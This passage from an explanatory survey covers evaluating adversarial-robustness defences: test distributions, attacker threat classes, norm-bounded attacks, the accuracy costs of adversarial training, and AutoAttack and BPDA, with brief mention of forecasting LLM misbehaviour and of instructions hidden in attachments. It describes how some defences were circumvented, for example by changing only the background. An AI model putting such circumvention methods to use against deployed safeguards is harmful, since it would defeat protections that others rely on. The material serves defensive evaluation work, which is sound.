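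Live traffic is the closest match, but usually only the company running the system can see it, and even the company's own sample has gaps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) replayed recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased OpenAI model to forecast how often it would misbehave. The sample included only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It is therefore little help in assessing a defence for business customers, or one against instructions hidden in attachments.

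Williams and colleagues found that a random sample of a company's past inputs predicted changes in behaviour better than prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where the rate of some bad behaviour changed by at least half between releases, the random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding rare failures. A failure that occurs three times per 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 100,000, but anything much rarer will probably be missing.

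### Subgroups that an average hides

A sample can have the right overall proportions and still lead to a bad decision if the evaluator looks only at average accuracy. In a common example, the training photographs usually show waterbirds against water and land birds against land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. It then fails on the few waterbirds photographed on land.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied a simplified version with two cues, a reliable one (the bird) and an unreliable one (the background). They used a formula for the accuracy in each group. Suppose either cue alone would separate the classes about 84% of the time if it always matched the label, and the background fits the bird in 95% of photographs. The formula then gives:

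| Classifier | Background fits (95%) | Background misleads (5%) | Average over photographs | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the bird | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Weights both cues equally | 92% | 50% | 90% | 71% |

The second classifier scores six points higher on an ordinary test set, but it does no better than chance on photographs with a misleading background. Giving each group of photographs equal weight in the average reveals this failure.

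Adversarial training can make this worse by increasing a model's reliance on the unreliable cue. But Wang and colleagues found that training against attacks limited by the max-norm reduces that reliance when the unreliable cue is only moderately common, or when the reliable cue is easy to learn. The evidence comes from artificial data and simple linear classifiers, so an evaluator cannot use it to predict the effect on a real image model. The evaluator has to measure each group separately, before and after adding the defence.

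### How robustness changes with the data

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) showed that a defence that works on one set of photographs may not work equally well on a similar set, even when the change makes no difference to what the pictures show.

They began with an artificial case. Spread points evenly through a cube with *d* dimensions, and label each point by whether its first coordinate is above one half. An attacker who can shift every coordinate by up to ε can flip the label only for points within ε of the boundary, which is a share of 2ε. Now rearrange the points so that the label depends on whether the average of all the coordinates is above one half. A perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker can now flip at least

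$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

of the points, because small shifts in all the coordinates add up. With the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph and a budget of 8/255, the vulnerable share rises from about 6% to at least 92%.

Ding and colleagues then made new versions of real datasets. They made some versions of CIFAR-10 by pushing every colour value towards its minimum or maximum, which makes the colours harsher, and others by pulling every value towards the middle. They also reduced Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, to outlines. They trained new models on each version and tested them on the same version.

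| Data | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, colours pulled to the middle | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, harsh colours (level 16) | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, original | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, outlines | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

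Clean accuracy on the three versions of CIFAR-10 differed by about two points after ordinary training, but robust accuracy ranged from 33.0% to 79.4% after adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points on the original CIFAR-10 and 16.3 on the version with muted colours. For clothes, it lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 points on the pictures and 1.1 on the outlines. Brightening or darkening the photographs also changed the results of adversarial training considerably, so a different camera setting might change them too.

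A company could not gain this robustness just by making its customers' photographs harsher, because the experiment's attack budget applied to the processed picture, and the processing greatly magnifies small changes to mid-range colours. The researchers tested two explanations for the differences, the room an attacker has within the permitted colour range and the distance between classes, but neither fully accounted for them. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of a new data source rather than calculate it in advance.

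Ding and colleagues retrained their models for each version of the data, but a deployed model usually stays the same while its inputs change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *OODRobustBench*, testing 706 robust models on 23 kinds of changed input, including fog, blur, noise and photographs from other collections. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against the usual max-norm attacks, and by 27 points for ImageNet models. For the model that was most robust on the original CIFAR-10 test set, robust accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 44.4% and clean accuracy from 93.2% to 76.0%.

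Models that did well on the original test set generally did well on the changed inputs too, so a benchmark result can still help an evaluator choose between models. But there were exceptions, such as one training method that lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the photographs contained random noise, compared with an average loss of nine.

Later work gives further reasons to test on more than one kind of input. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model can outperform others at one strength of disturbance and do worse than them at a slightly higher one. *Generalist++* (2025) compares methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 photographs that are heavily corrupted but not attacked. With a small network, a variant called IAT was 2.6 points less accurate than standard adversarial training, but with a larger network it was 2.6 points more accurate.

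Drift over time is a similar problem, and how recent the sample should be depends on the system. A sample from a long period covers more kinds of input and evens out seasonal patterns, while a short, recent one is closer to what will arrive next. Williams and colleagues estimated that if the rest of their simulation had been perfect, using conversations from the previous model's deployment instead of the new one's would have produced a largest forecasting error of about a factor of 2.5. The Biggio framework can also include drift by letting the untouched distribution depend on time, with the attacker's part changing in response.

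### Attackers who react

Attackers change their inputs in response to the defence, while ordinary inputs drift for unrelated reasons. Gilmer and colleagues described this difference in terms of who moves first. If attackers choose a method without regard to the defender's model, their inputs have a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. For example, spammers used to misspell words that filters looked for, and researchers built a filter that could handle the misspellings. This was practical because the trick was common at the time, even though the filter could still make errors on other inputs.

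If the attack depends on the defender's model, the inputs have no fixed distribution. Each new model leads to different attacks, and a file of last year's attacks mostly shows what worked against last year's model. Past traffic can also mislead because attackers whom the old system banned are missing from later logs, and unnoticed attacks appear in the logs as ordinary inputs. The proportion of inputs that are attacks may also change, because a weak defence can attract attackers and a strong one may send them elsewhere.

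An evaluator can deal with part of this by holding the attacker's method constant instead of the attacker's inputs. In the spam experiment, the simulated spammer applied the same rule to each filter's own weights, so the eight filters faced different altered emails. Preparing the emails against one filter and reusing them for the other seven would have made the comparison unfair to the first.

### Testing several scenarios

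Biggio and colleagues held that nobody can predict how many attacks a classifier will face, or of what kind. They recommended a "what-if" analysis, in which the designer simulates several plausible situations before releasing the system. Each situation needs its own class frequencies, manipulated shares and method of manipulation, as well as assumptions about what the attacker knows and may do. For a spam filter, the scenarios might look like this:

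| Scenario | Spam among all emails | Manipulated share of spam | Words changed | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 67% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| A few spammers use known tricks | 67% | 20% | up to 10 | 13% |
| A large campaign | 90% | 50% | up to 10 | 45% |
| All spammers adapt to the new filter | 67% | 100% | up to 30 | 67% |

If one filter does best in every scenario, as the logistic regression filter with 20,000 words did, the evaluator can choose it without knowing which scenario will occur. If different filters win in different scenarios, the evaluator should find the point at which the ranking changes, such as the 1% share in the network example, and look for evidence about which side of that point the system will be on. The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

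Scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they omit any attack that nobody thought of. They are still better than assuming that an attacker is never present or always present, the two extremes that Goodfellow criticised.

### Signs of a badly specified distribution

Several problems are visible before release:

- The description gives no class frequencies or manipulated shares, so two people following it would draw different test sets.
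- Every candidate model faces the same file of attacks, although real attackers could adapt to each one.
- Some training examples are more recent than the test examples.
- The sample leaves out the customers, products or file types that the defence is meant to protect.
- The test set is large, but its attacks are copies of a few originals.
- The evaluator has tried only one attack share or one strength of disturbance, and does not know whether a slightly different value would change the decision.
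- The results contain only an average, and nobody can say how the model does on the smallest group that matters.

Another sign, visible only after release, is that measured error rates are far from the forecast. The evaluator should check the test set-up before changing the description of the inputs. In the worst forecast by Williams and colleagues, a type of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved, rather than from a change in what users asked.

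## Specifying the class of adversarial inputs

The adversarial inputs a model can expect depend on what attackers are free to send. A spammer can write any email that carries the advertisement, while someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable. If a defence's attack class leaves out what real attackers do, its robust accuracy is a poor predictor of how often they will succeed.

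### Five kinds of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by whether they choose the input they start from, and by what the finished input has to keep.

| Kind of input | Starting point | What limits the attacker | Real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Given | Nobody may be able to tell the altered input from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Given | The input must still show the same thing | Software that looks for illegal streams of a pay-per-view boxing match |
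| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The input must seem genuine to people nearby | Cameras that watch for banned visitors, with guards on site |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | The input must carry a certain kind of content | Spam filter |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Only what the attacker can physically produce | Face unlock on a stolen phone |

In the boxing case, viewers want the attacker to succeed and will accept a cropped picture, a large border or a recording of somebody's television, so the attacker can make changes that anyone would notice.

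In the camera example, a group of banned people wants to get any one member inside. The guards don't know their faces, but they check that every visitor's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour, so an intruder can wear any disguise that passes for a real face. Without the guards, intruders could wear anything, and the camera's input would be unconstrained. The right class of adversarial inputs therefore depends on the people around a system as well as on the model.

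Spammers often put their text in an image built from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Malware authors are in a similar position, but their content is a program that must still do harm, and how people perceive it may not matter.

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case that requires an attacker's changes to be indistinguishable. A subtle change may give an attacker deniability or delay detection, but an attacker who can't manage one can make a visible change or start from a different input. One proposed example was a driver who alters a number plate imperceptibly to avoid traffic fines. A misread plate would only send the photograph to a human reviewer, so the driver would do better with a retractable cover or a spray that overexposes the picture. Another example was a forger who alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. The bank would quickly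 reverse the payment once a teller compared the amount with the image of the cheque.

A max-norm budget does not match any of the five kinds. It comes closest to indistinguishable change, but one picture may look almost the same as the original while another at the same distance looks obviously spoiled.

Gilmer and colleagues called their examples sketches and did not claim the list was complete. They asked anyone who studies a class of attacks for security reasons to name at least one real system that the class fits.

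### An unbroken defence outside its class

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence against attackers with more freedom than it assumed. They used the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best defence for that dataset. Its attack class allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried to break the model within that limit, and none had succeeded.

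The imagined setting is a website that screens uploads for embarrassing pictures of a particular person. The attacker can change a picture in any way that leaves the person recognisable. For MNIST, the corresponding rule is that the altered image must clearly show the original digit.

The first attack changed only the background. Gilmer and colleagues counted a pixel as foreground if it was brighter than 0.7 or lay within two horizontal or vertical steps of such a pixel. The attacker could set every other pixel to any value. The defended model's accuracy fell to 0%.

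The second attack drew a line at a random angle across the digit and tried again until the model made a mistake. It used no information about the model's parameters, architecture or training data, and it needed a median of six queries.

Neither attack counts as breaking the defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack paper must stay within the class of inputs specified for the defence, because the defence's claims don't cover other inputs. They still consider results from outside the class useful, because they can show that a system has limited practical value. The MNIST model did what its developers had claimed, but a website with this problem would need a different claim.

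A larger budget would not have solved the problem. The altered images were so far from the originals in every norm of this family that a budget large enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits.

### Why robustness may not carry over

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist two particular attack classes at once. One class has a max-norm budget. The other limits the sum-norm (ℓ₁), which adds up the sizes of all the changes:

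$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j|$$

An attacker with a sum-norm budget can make a few large changes or many tiny ones.

In their artificial data, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong cue and many weak ones. The strong cue usually equals the label. Each weak cue has a mean slightly on the label's side of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If there are 10,000 weak cues, each with a mean 0.02 from zero, their total has a mean 200 from zero and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds them up is right about 98% of the time.

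A max-norm attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak cue at once, which moves the centre of their total from 200 to −200 and defeats a classifier that relies on them. The same attacker barely changes the strong cue. A sum-norm attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong cue, defeating a classifier that relies on it, but can move the total of the weak cues by only 2.

Combining the cues does not help. If the sum-norm attacker reverses the strong cue of a +1 input, the result looks just like a −1 input whose weak cues the max-norm attacker has shifted. No classifier can tell the two apart, so every classifier's average error rate over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than guessing.

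Results on real photographs were less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models with a max-norm budget of 4/255 and a sum-norm budget of 2000/255. The sum-norm budget is enough to move seven colour values from one end of the scale to the other. They then let the attacker use whichever class of attack worked better on each photograph. An undefended model scored 0%. A model trained only against max-norm attacks scored 16.4%, down from 71.0% against max-norm attacks alone, while one trained only against sum-norm attacks still scored 53.1%. Some robustness carried over between the classes, but much more from sum-norm to max-norm attacks than the reverse.

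A model that becomes more robust to one ordinary disturbance can also become less robust to another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained part of this pattern by spatial frequency. A picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, in which high frequencies carry fine detail and low frequencies carry gradual changes. Noise and many kinds of blur mostly affect the high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low ones. Adversarial training makes a model rely more on low frequencies, so it should improve robustness to noise and blur but reduce robustness to fog and contrast changes.

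| CIFAR-10 test photographs | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17 points in fog, nearly twice the drop on clean photographs. The contrast result fits less well, because the drop was five points, smaller than on clean photographs. However, in an earlier experiment that Yin and colleagues cite, adversarial training lowered accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%.

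AutoAugment trains a model on a mix of image transformations that was originally tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the mix because the test included them, and the model still did better than the ordinary one on all five rows. Nobody designed the test's disturbances to fool the model, so the results don't show that AutoAugment would resist an attacker.

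Frequencies did not predict every result. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a defence protects against a disturbance just because the disturbance resembles one used in training.

### The cost of covering several classes

To make one model robust to several classes, Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image with an attack from each class and trained on the most damaging result. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker could choose between the max-norm and sum-norm classes. A model as robust to each class as one trained against that class alone could have reached 66.2%. Across their experiments, training against several classes usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each alone.

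Results on MNIST were worse. Separate models resisted max-norm, sum-norm and Euclidean attacks (Euclidean attacks limit the square root of the sum of squared changes), but a single model trained against all three reached only about 50% accuracy under these attacks. This was partly because the model learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Doing so stopped max-norm attacks, but against the other two classes it mainly hid the gradient from the attack programs used in training.

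An attacker may also combine classes. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST model against both max-norm changes and small rotations and shifts. The model scored 83.8% when the attacker could use only one of the two on each image, but 62.6% when the attacker could use a smaller amount of both. A specification that lists two kinds of change should therefore state whether the attacker may combine them.

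The problem remains in recent work. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 model trained against max-norm attacks on 12 types of attack. Its accuracy was 51.0% against max-norm attacks and 56.3% against small colour shifts, but 6.3% against an attack that slightly distorts the picture's geometry. When the attacker could pick the most damaging of the 12 for each photograph, accuracy was 1.3%. The best of four added training penalties raised this to 8.4%, still below the 10% expected from random guessing, and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 85.5% to 78.0%.

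Dai and colleagues also studied defenders who learn of a new attack after releasing a model and then update it. Retraining briefly on the new attack alone can weaken the earlier protection. One model's accuracy under Euclidean attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5% after an update against geometric distortions. A penalty on how far an attack can move the model's internal scores limited the fall to under eight points. Training from scratch on four attack types together took about 61 hours, compared with about nine for one type, and the resulting model withstood all four on only 37.4% of photographs.

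Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, built a network in which some layers have several specialised versions, and a router picks one for each input. They tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes rather than CIFAR-10's ten. The network withstood max-norm, sum-norm and Euclidean attacks on 18.2% of the photographs, about two points more than the better of two earlier methods. Its clean accuracy was 58.3%. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, reported a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several norms.

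*AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a defence that cleans up each picture before classifying it. One version, tuned only on max-norm attacks, scored 65.1% against sum-norm attacks and 73.6% against Euclidean ones on CIFAR-10. Some caution is sensible, because Talluri recounts that the robustness of an earlier family of such defences collapsed once testers computed the gradients correctly and allowed for the defence's randomness. The two classes of attack it wasn't tuned on also consist of small changes to colour values, so the result does not show that the defence would work against cropping or a new background.

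### Models that ignore changes that matter

An attack class can also be too wide. Standard tests reuse the original label, which is wrong if a permitted change alters what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, and models that were too insensitive to changes in the input still classified it as a 3.

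To make such images automatically, they took an MNIST digit, found the nearest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the first towards the second as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits. At a max-norm budget of 0.4, the automatic method changed people's answers on 37% of the images and the manual method on 88%.

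One of the tested models had a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatically altered images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the class it covered included images whose right answer had changed, and a standard robustness test would have marked the model's wrong answers on those images as correct.

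When alterations within a budget of 0.3 changed how people labeled an image, an undefended model matched the new label 33% of the time, while a model adversarially trained at that budget never did. Larger training budgets made models less sensitive to these changes, and even models trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended model. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but models trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

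The difficulty comes from using a distance that does not match human judgement. Under such a distance, some changes that alter a picture's meaning are smaller than others that preserve it. If the model is made robust only to small changes, larger harmless ones can still fool it, but if it is made robust to large changes, it has to ignore some small meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance free of this problem would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a distance could label each new picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

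The experiments used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to such large changes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, the usual limit on perturbations is 8/255, well below the 25/255 at which noise can reliably fool human labellers, according to work cited in the paper. But some defences have aimed for robustness at 32/255, where an attacker can turn a picture of one class into something resembling another.

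### The case for norm-bounded classes

Despite these problems, Carlini and colleagues defend research on small perturbations. They accept that the threat model is highly limited and does not perfectly match real threats. But it is well defined, so researchers can state exactly what a defence should withstand and look for a counterexample. They also think a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats. Goodfellow writes in a footnote to *Motivating the Rules of the Game* that work on small perturbations may later help with security if it reveals basic faults in deep networks.

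Critics could show that published defences were weaker than reported partly because the developers had specified exactly which changes the defences covered. If a defence instead claims to withstand "any picture that is still recognisable", people have to judge every disputed image. But a precisely specified class can still be the wrong one, as the MNIST model with the proof shows.

The argument about realistic threats works when the realistic attacker can do everything the norm-bounded attacker can. Someone who can change a picture in any way that preserves its content can also make tiny changes to its pixels. Given the same knowledge and starting pictures, that attacker must succeed at least as often as the norm-bounded one. But a phone thief standing in front of the camera can't set each pixel's value, and an intruder on a computer network usually doesn't have the detector's gradients.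 A model could therefore fail the norm-bounded test and still withstand either attacker.

A norm-bounded test can help rule out a model that needs to resist an attacker with full control of the pixels, but passing the test is weak evidence that the model is secure. The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues withstood small perturbations but scored 0% when only the background changed.

To justify a loss of clean accuracy in a deployed system, the evaluator therefore needs evidence that real attackers make small changes, or that the robustness carries over to the changes they make. The CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that some robustness may carry over, but the amount varies so much between attacks that the evaluator has to measure it.

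### Writing the class down

A specification should let two people who have never met build the same attacks. For the boxing broadcaster, it might look like this:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker and goal | Someone streaming to people who have not paid, who wants the detector to miss the stream |
| Starting input | The live broadcast, which the attacker cannot choose |
| Permitted changes | Cropping, borders, mirroring and re-filming, in any combination |
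| What must survive | Nine out of ten test viewers can follow the match |
| Knowledge | How the detector works, but not its parameters |
| Tries | Three streams before the site closes the account |
| Left out | Stolen staff passwords, audio-only streams |

If the permitted changes have a numerical limit, the way they are measured should suit the data. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting the altered features when each feature is either present or absent, as with words in a spam filter. A specification may also need several limits, though training one model for several attack strengths is a separate problem.

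They recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can qualify, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover them by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

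No list of permitted changes will include every trick, so Gilmer and colleagues suggested leaving some kinds of content-preserving change out of training and using them only for testing. The broadcaster could train its detector on cropped and bordered streams and test it on mirrored ones. If accuracy drops sharply, the detector has learned particular tricks and will probably miss others. A good result is less informative, since random transformations are usually easier to withstand than ones an attacker has designed.

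A badly chosen class can often be spotted before any testing, because nobody can name a system whose attackers would stay within its limits, or because attackers have an easier way to reach the same goal, such as knocking over a stop sign. Showing people a sample of altered inputs can reveal that a class is too wide, because they will disagree with the original labels. If the undefended model does better than the defended one on plausible attacks just outside the limits, the class is probably too narrow.

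Robust accuracy should never rise when the attacker gains more freedom, because a stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can. Gilmer and colleagues call a measured rise "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the attack program has missed errors.

After release, the evaluator can compare the attacks that succeeded with the class written in the specification. If most of them fall outside that class, the defence may be working as specified but doing little to protect the system, and any decision to keep it should take into account the share of attacks it covers. The solution may be a change outside the model. For example, a voice assistant that alerts its owner to every command it receives makes a hidden command much harder to use, even when the speech recogniser makes mistakes.

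## Measuring the accuracy lost and the robustness gained

Measuring the effect of a defence requires the clean and robust accuracy of both the defended model and an undefended baseline. The difference in clean accuracy is the accuracy lost, and the difference in robust accuracy is the robustness gained.

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 includes an undefended and a defended network of the same design. The undefended one has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The defended one, in 18th place, has a clean accuracy of 93.69% and a robust accuracy of 63.89%. On these figures, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 63.9.

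An evaluator can get the same four numbers for a new system in this order:

1. Choose the undefended baseline before seeing any results.
2. Run both models on the same sample of ordinary inputs, drawn from the expected distribution.
3. Attack both models within the same attack class, adapting the attack to each.
4. Work out how far chance could have moved the two differences.

Attacking the undefended baseline is a way to check the attack program. Undefended models usually score close to zero under attack, so if the baseline scores well, the program probably has a fault.

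### Choosing the undefended baseline

Both networks in the example are WideResNet-28-10s, image classifiers with 28 layers that are ten times the usual width. RobustBench's undefended copy scores 94.78%, but Bunzel reports 96.0% for the same design. The defended network scores 2.3 points below Bunzel's figure and 5.8 points below the best undefended CIFAR-10 model on record, which has a different design and scores 99.5%.

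The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To isolate the effect of the defence, the evaluator should train the same network on the same data with and without it. To find out how much accuracy a company would lose by adopting the defence, the evaluator should compare the defended model with the one the company would otherwise deploy, whatever its design. If the classifier has to run on a phone, for example, the baseline shouldn't be a model too large to run on one.

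Training data can also distort the comparison. The defended network in the example learned from 10 million synthetic images as well as the usual photographs, and the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 model learned from 300 million. Those extra images might also make an undefended network more accurate. If so, comparing the defended network with an undefended one of the same design that learned only from the usual photographs understates the accuracy lost to the defense.

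### The cost across 186 models

Papers on defences usually report the clean and robust accuracy of the defended model but leave out the undefended baseline. Bunzel gives the example of a paper that reports a clean accuracy of 84%. Without a baseline, a reader can't tell whether the defence lowered clean accuracy by two points, which a company might accept in return for protection against possible attacks, or by ten, which might make the model unusable.

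Bunzel's VanillaBench supplies the missing undefended ("vanilla") baselines for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The models fall into four tracks, each with its own dataset and perturbation budget. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Track | Models | Cost against the best undefended model | Same, ten most robust models only | Cost against the same or nearest architecture | Cost against exactly the same architecture |
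|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max-norm 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, max-norm 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, max-norm 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best undefended models tend to have newer or larger designs than the defended ones, and some were trained on far more data. Comparing a defended model with one of them therefore adds the effect of a better network to the effect of the defence. On the first CIFAR-10 track, the best undefended model scores 99.5%, while the typical architecture match scores 96.0%. That 3.5-point difference accounts for most of the gap between 12.0 and 7.6 points.

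The averages over all models include weak defences from as early as 2018. Someone choosing a model today would look at the most robust ones, which lose only half as much accuracy as the average on the first CIFAR-10 track. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even the ten most robust models are far less accurate on expected inputs than the best undefended model.

Bunzel also compared each defended model with the best undefended one available in its year of publication, but this changed the averages by at most slightly more than a tenth of a point. Undefended models had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019, so the baseline for later defences was almost the same either way.

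Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these matches are proxies, which use a related network because nobody has published the exact network's undefended accuracy. All the ImageNet matches are exact, compared with 41 of 96 on the first CIFAR-10 track and 10 of 38 on CIFAR-100.

Using a proxy for the undefended model can understate the accuracy lost. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a large network popular for defences, is a smaller network that scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The leading defended model on the Euclidean track scores 95.51%, so the defence seems to have improved accuracy. More likely, an undefended network of the full size would have scored higher than the proxy.

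The proxies probably exaggerate the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100. Bunzel reports that the leading model on that dataset, with a clean accuracy of 75.13%, is 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly the proxy network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the leading model's true loss may be closer to six points than twenty. The exact matches avoid this problem, so their average loss of 14.0 points is a better estimate than 17.5.

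Bunzel took most of the ImageNet baselines from a standard collection of trained networks, using versions trained with the original recipe rather than a later, improved one. With the better recipe, the average loss of accuracy would probably exceed 8.5 points. Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables, for example by giving the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 models as 27% to 64%. The tables agree better with RobustBench.

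Despite these faults, the survey supports the claim that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. Every defended model scores below the best undefended one. A few score above the undefended model matched to them by architecture, but by at most 0.40 points, and on the Euclidean track all of those matches are proxies.

### How AutoAttack estimates robust accuracy

A weak attack leaves errors unfound and so overstates the benefit. AutoAttack, the program behind RobustBench's figures, has fixed settings, so a defence's developers can't weaken it by tuning it badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

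- **Auto-PGD** follows the gradient in many small steps to raise the model's loss, and adjusts the size of its steps as it goes.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD** pushes the photograph towards particular wrong answers. It uses a different loss, based on ratios between the model's scores, which still gives a useful gradient when the model is very confident.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The attack succeeds if that change fits the budget.
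- **Square Attack** uses no gradient. It alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that bring the model closer to an error.

The last part can catch models that resist the first three only because their gradients are uninformative.

Croce and colleagues give a small example in RobustBench's documentation, using 50 CIFAR-10 photographs and a shortened AutoAttack. The model labels 46 of them correctly. The first attack makes it mislabel 19 of these, and the second, run on the remaining 27, makes it mislabel one more. That leaves 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%. A simpler gradient attack on the same photographs had given 58%, so an evaluator who stopped there would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack by six points.

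A weak attack and a missing baseline together can make a useless defence look good. ClusTR, a defence on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, has a clean accuracy of 91.03% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The undefended network of the same design also has a robust accuracy of zero, but its clean accuracy is 94.78%. The defence therefore lowers clean accuracy by 3.75 points without improving robust accuracy. A weak attack would have hidden the failure to improve robustness, and without the baseline the lost accuracy would not have been visible either.

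### When an adaptive attack changes the ranking

AutoAttack treats every model the same way, so it isn't adaptive. Croce and colleagues argue that it can still estimate robustness fairly accurately if the benchmark restricts which defences may enter. RobustBench generally accepts only models that have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run their own optimisation before producing an output. It also invites researchers to submit better attacks, and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it.

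This matters for the leading models in Bunzel's survey, which uses AutoAttack scores alone. All four use MeanSparse, a step added after adversarial training that smooths out small variations in the network's internal values. The step also flattens the gradient that an attack would follow. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, which uses the real step to compute the model's answer but a simpler one to compute the gradient. RobustBench attributes its lower scores for MeanSparse on CIFAR-100 and the first CIFAR-10 track to BPDA, and its scores on the other two tracks are also lower.

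| Track | MeanSparse, clean accuracy | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known attack | Current leader, clean and robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max-norm | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 93.68%, 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 95.51% | 87.28% | 84.33% | 95.54%, 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% | 75.22%, 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% | 58.92% | 78.62%, 59.68% |

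MeanSparse loses first place on every track. The new leader on the first CIFAR-10 track is the network to which MeanSparse's developers had added their extra step. That network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The extra step seemed to add 1.6 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the network does slightly better without it under the best known attacks.

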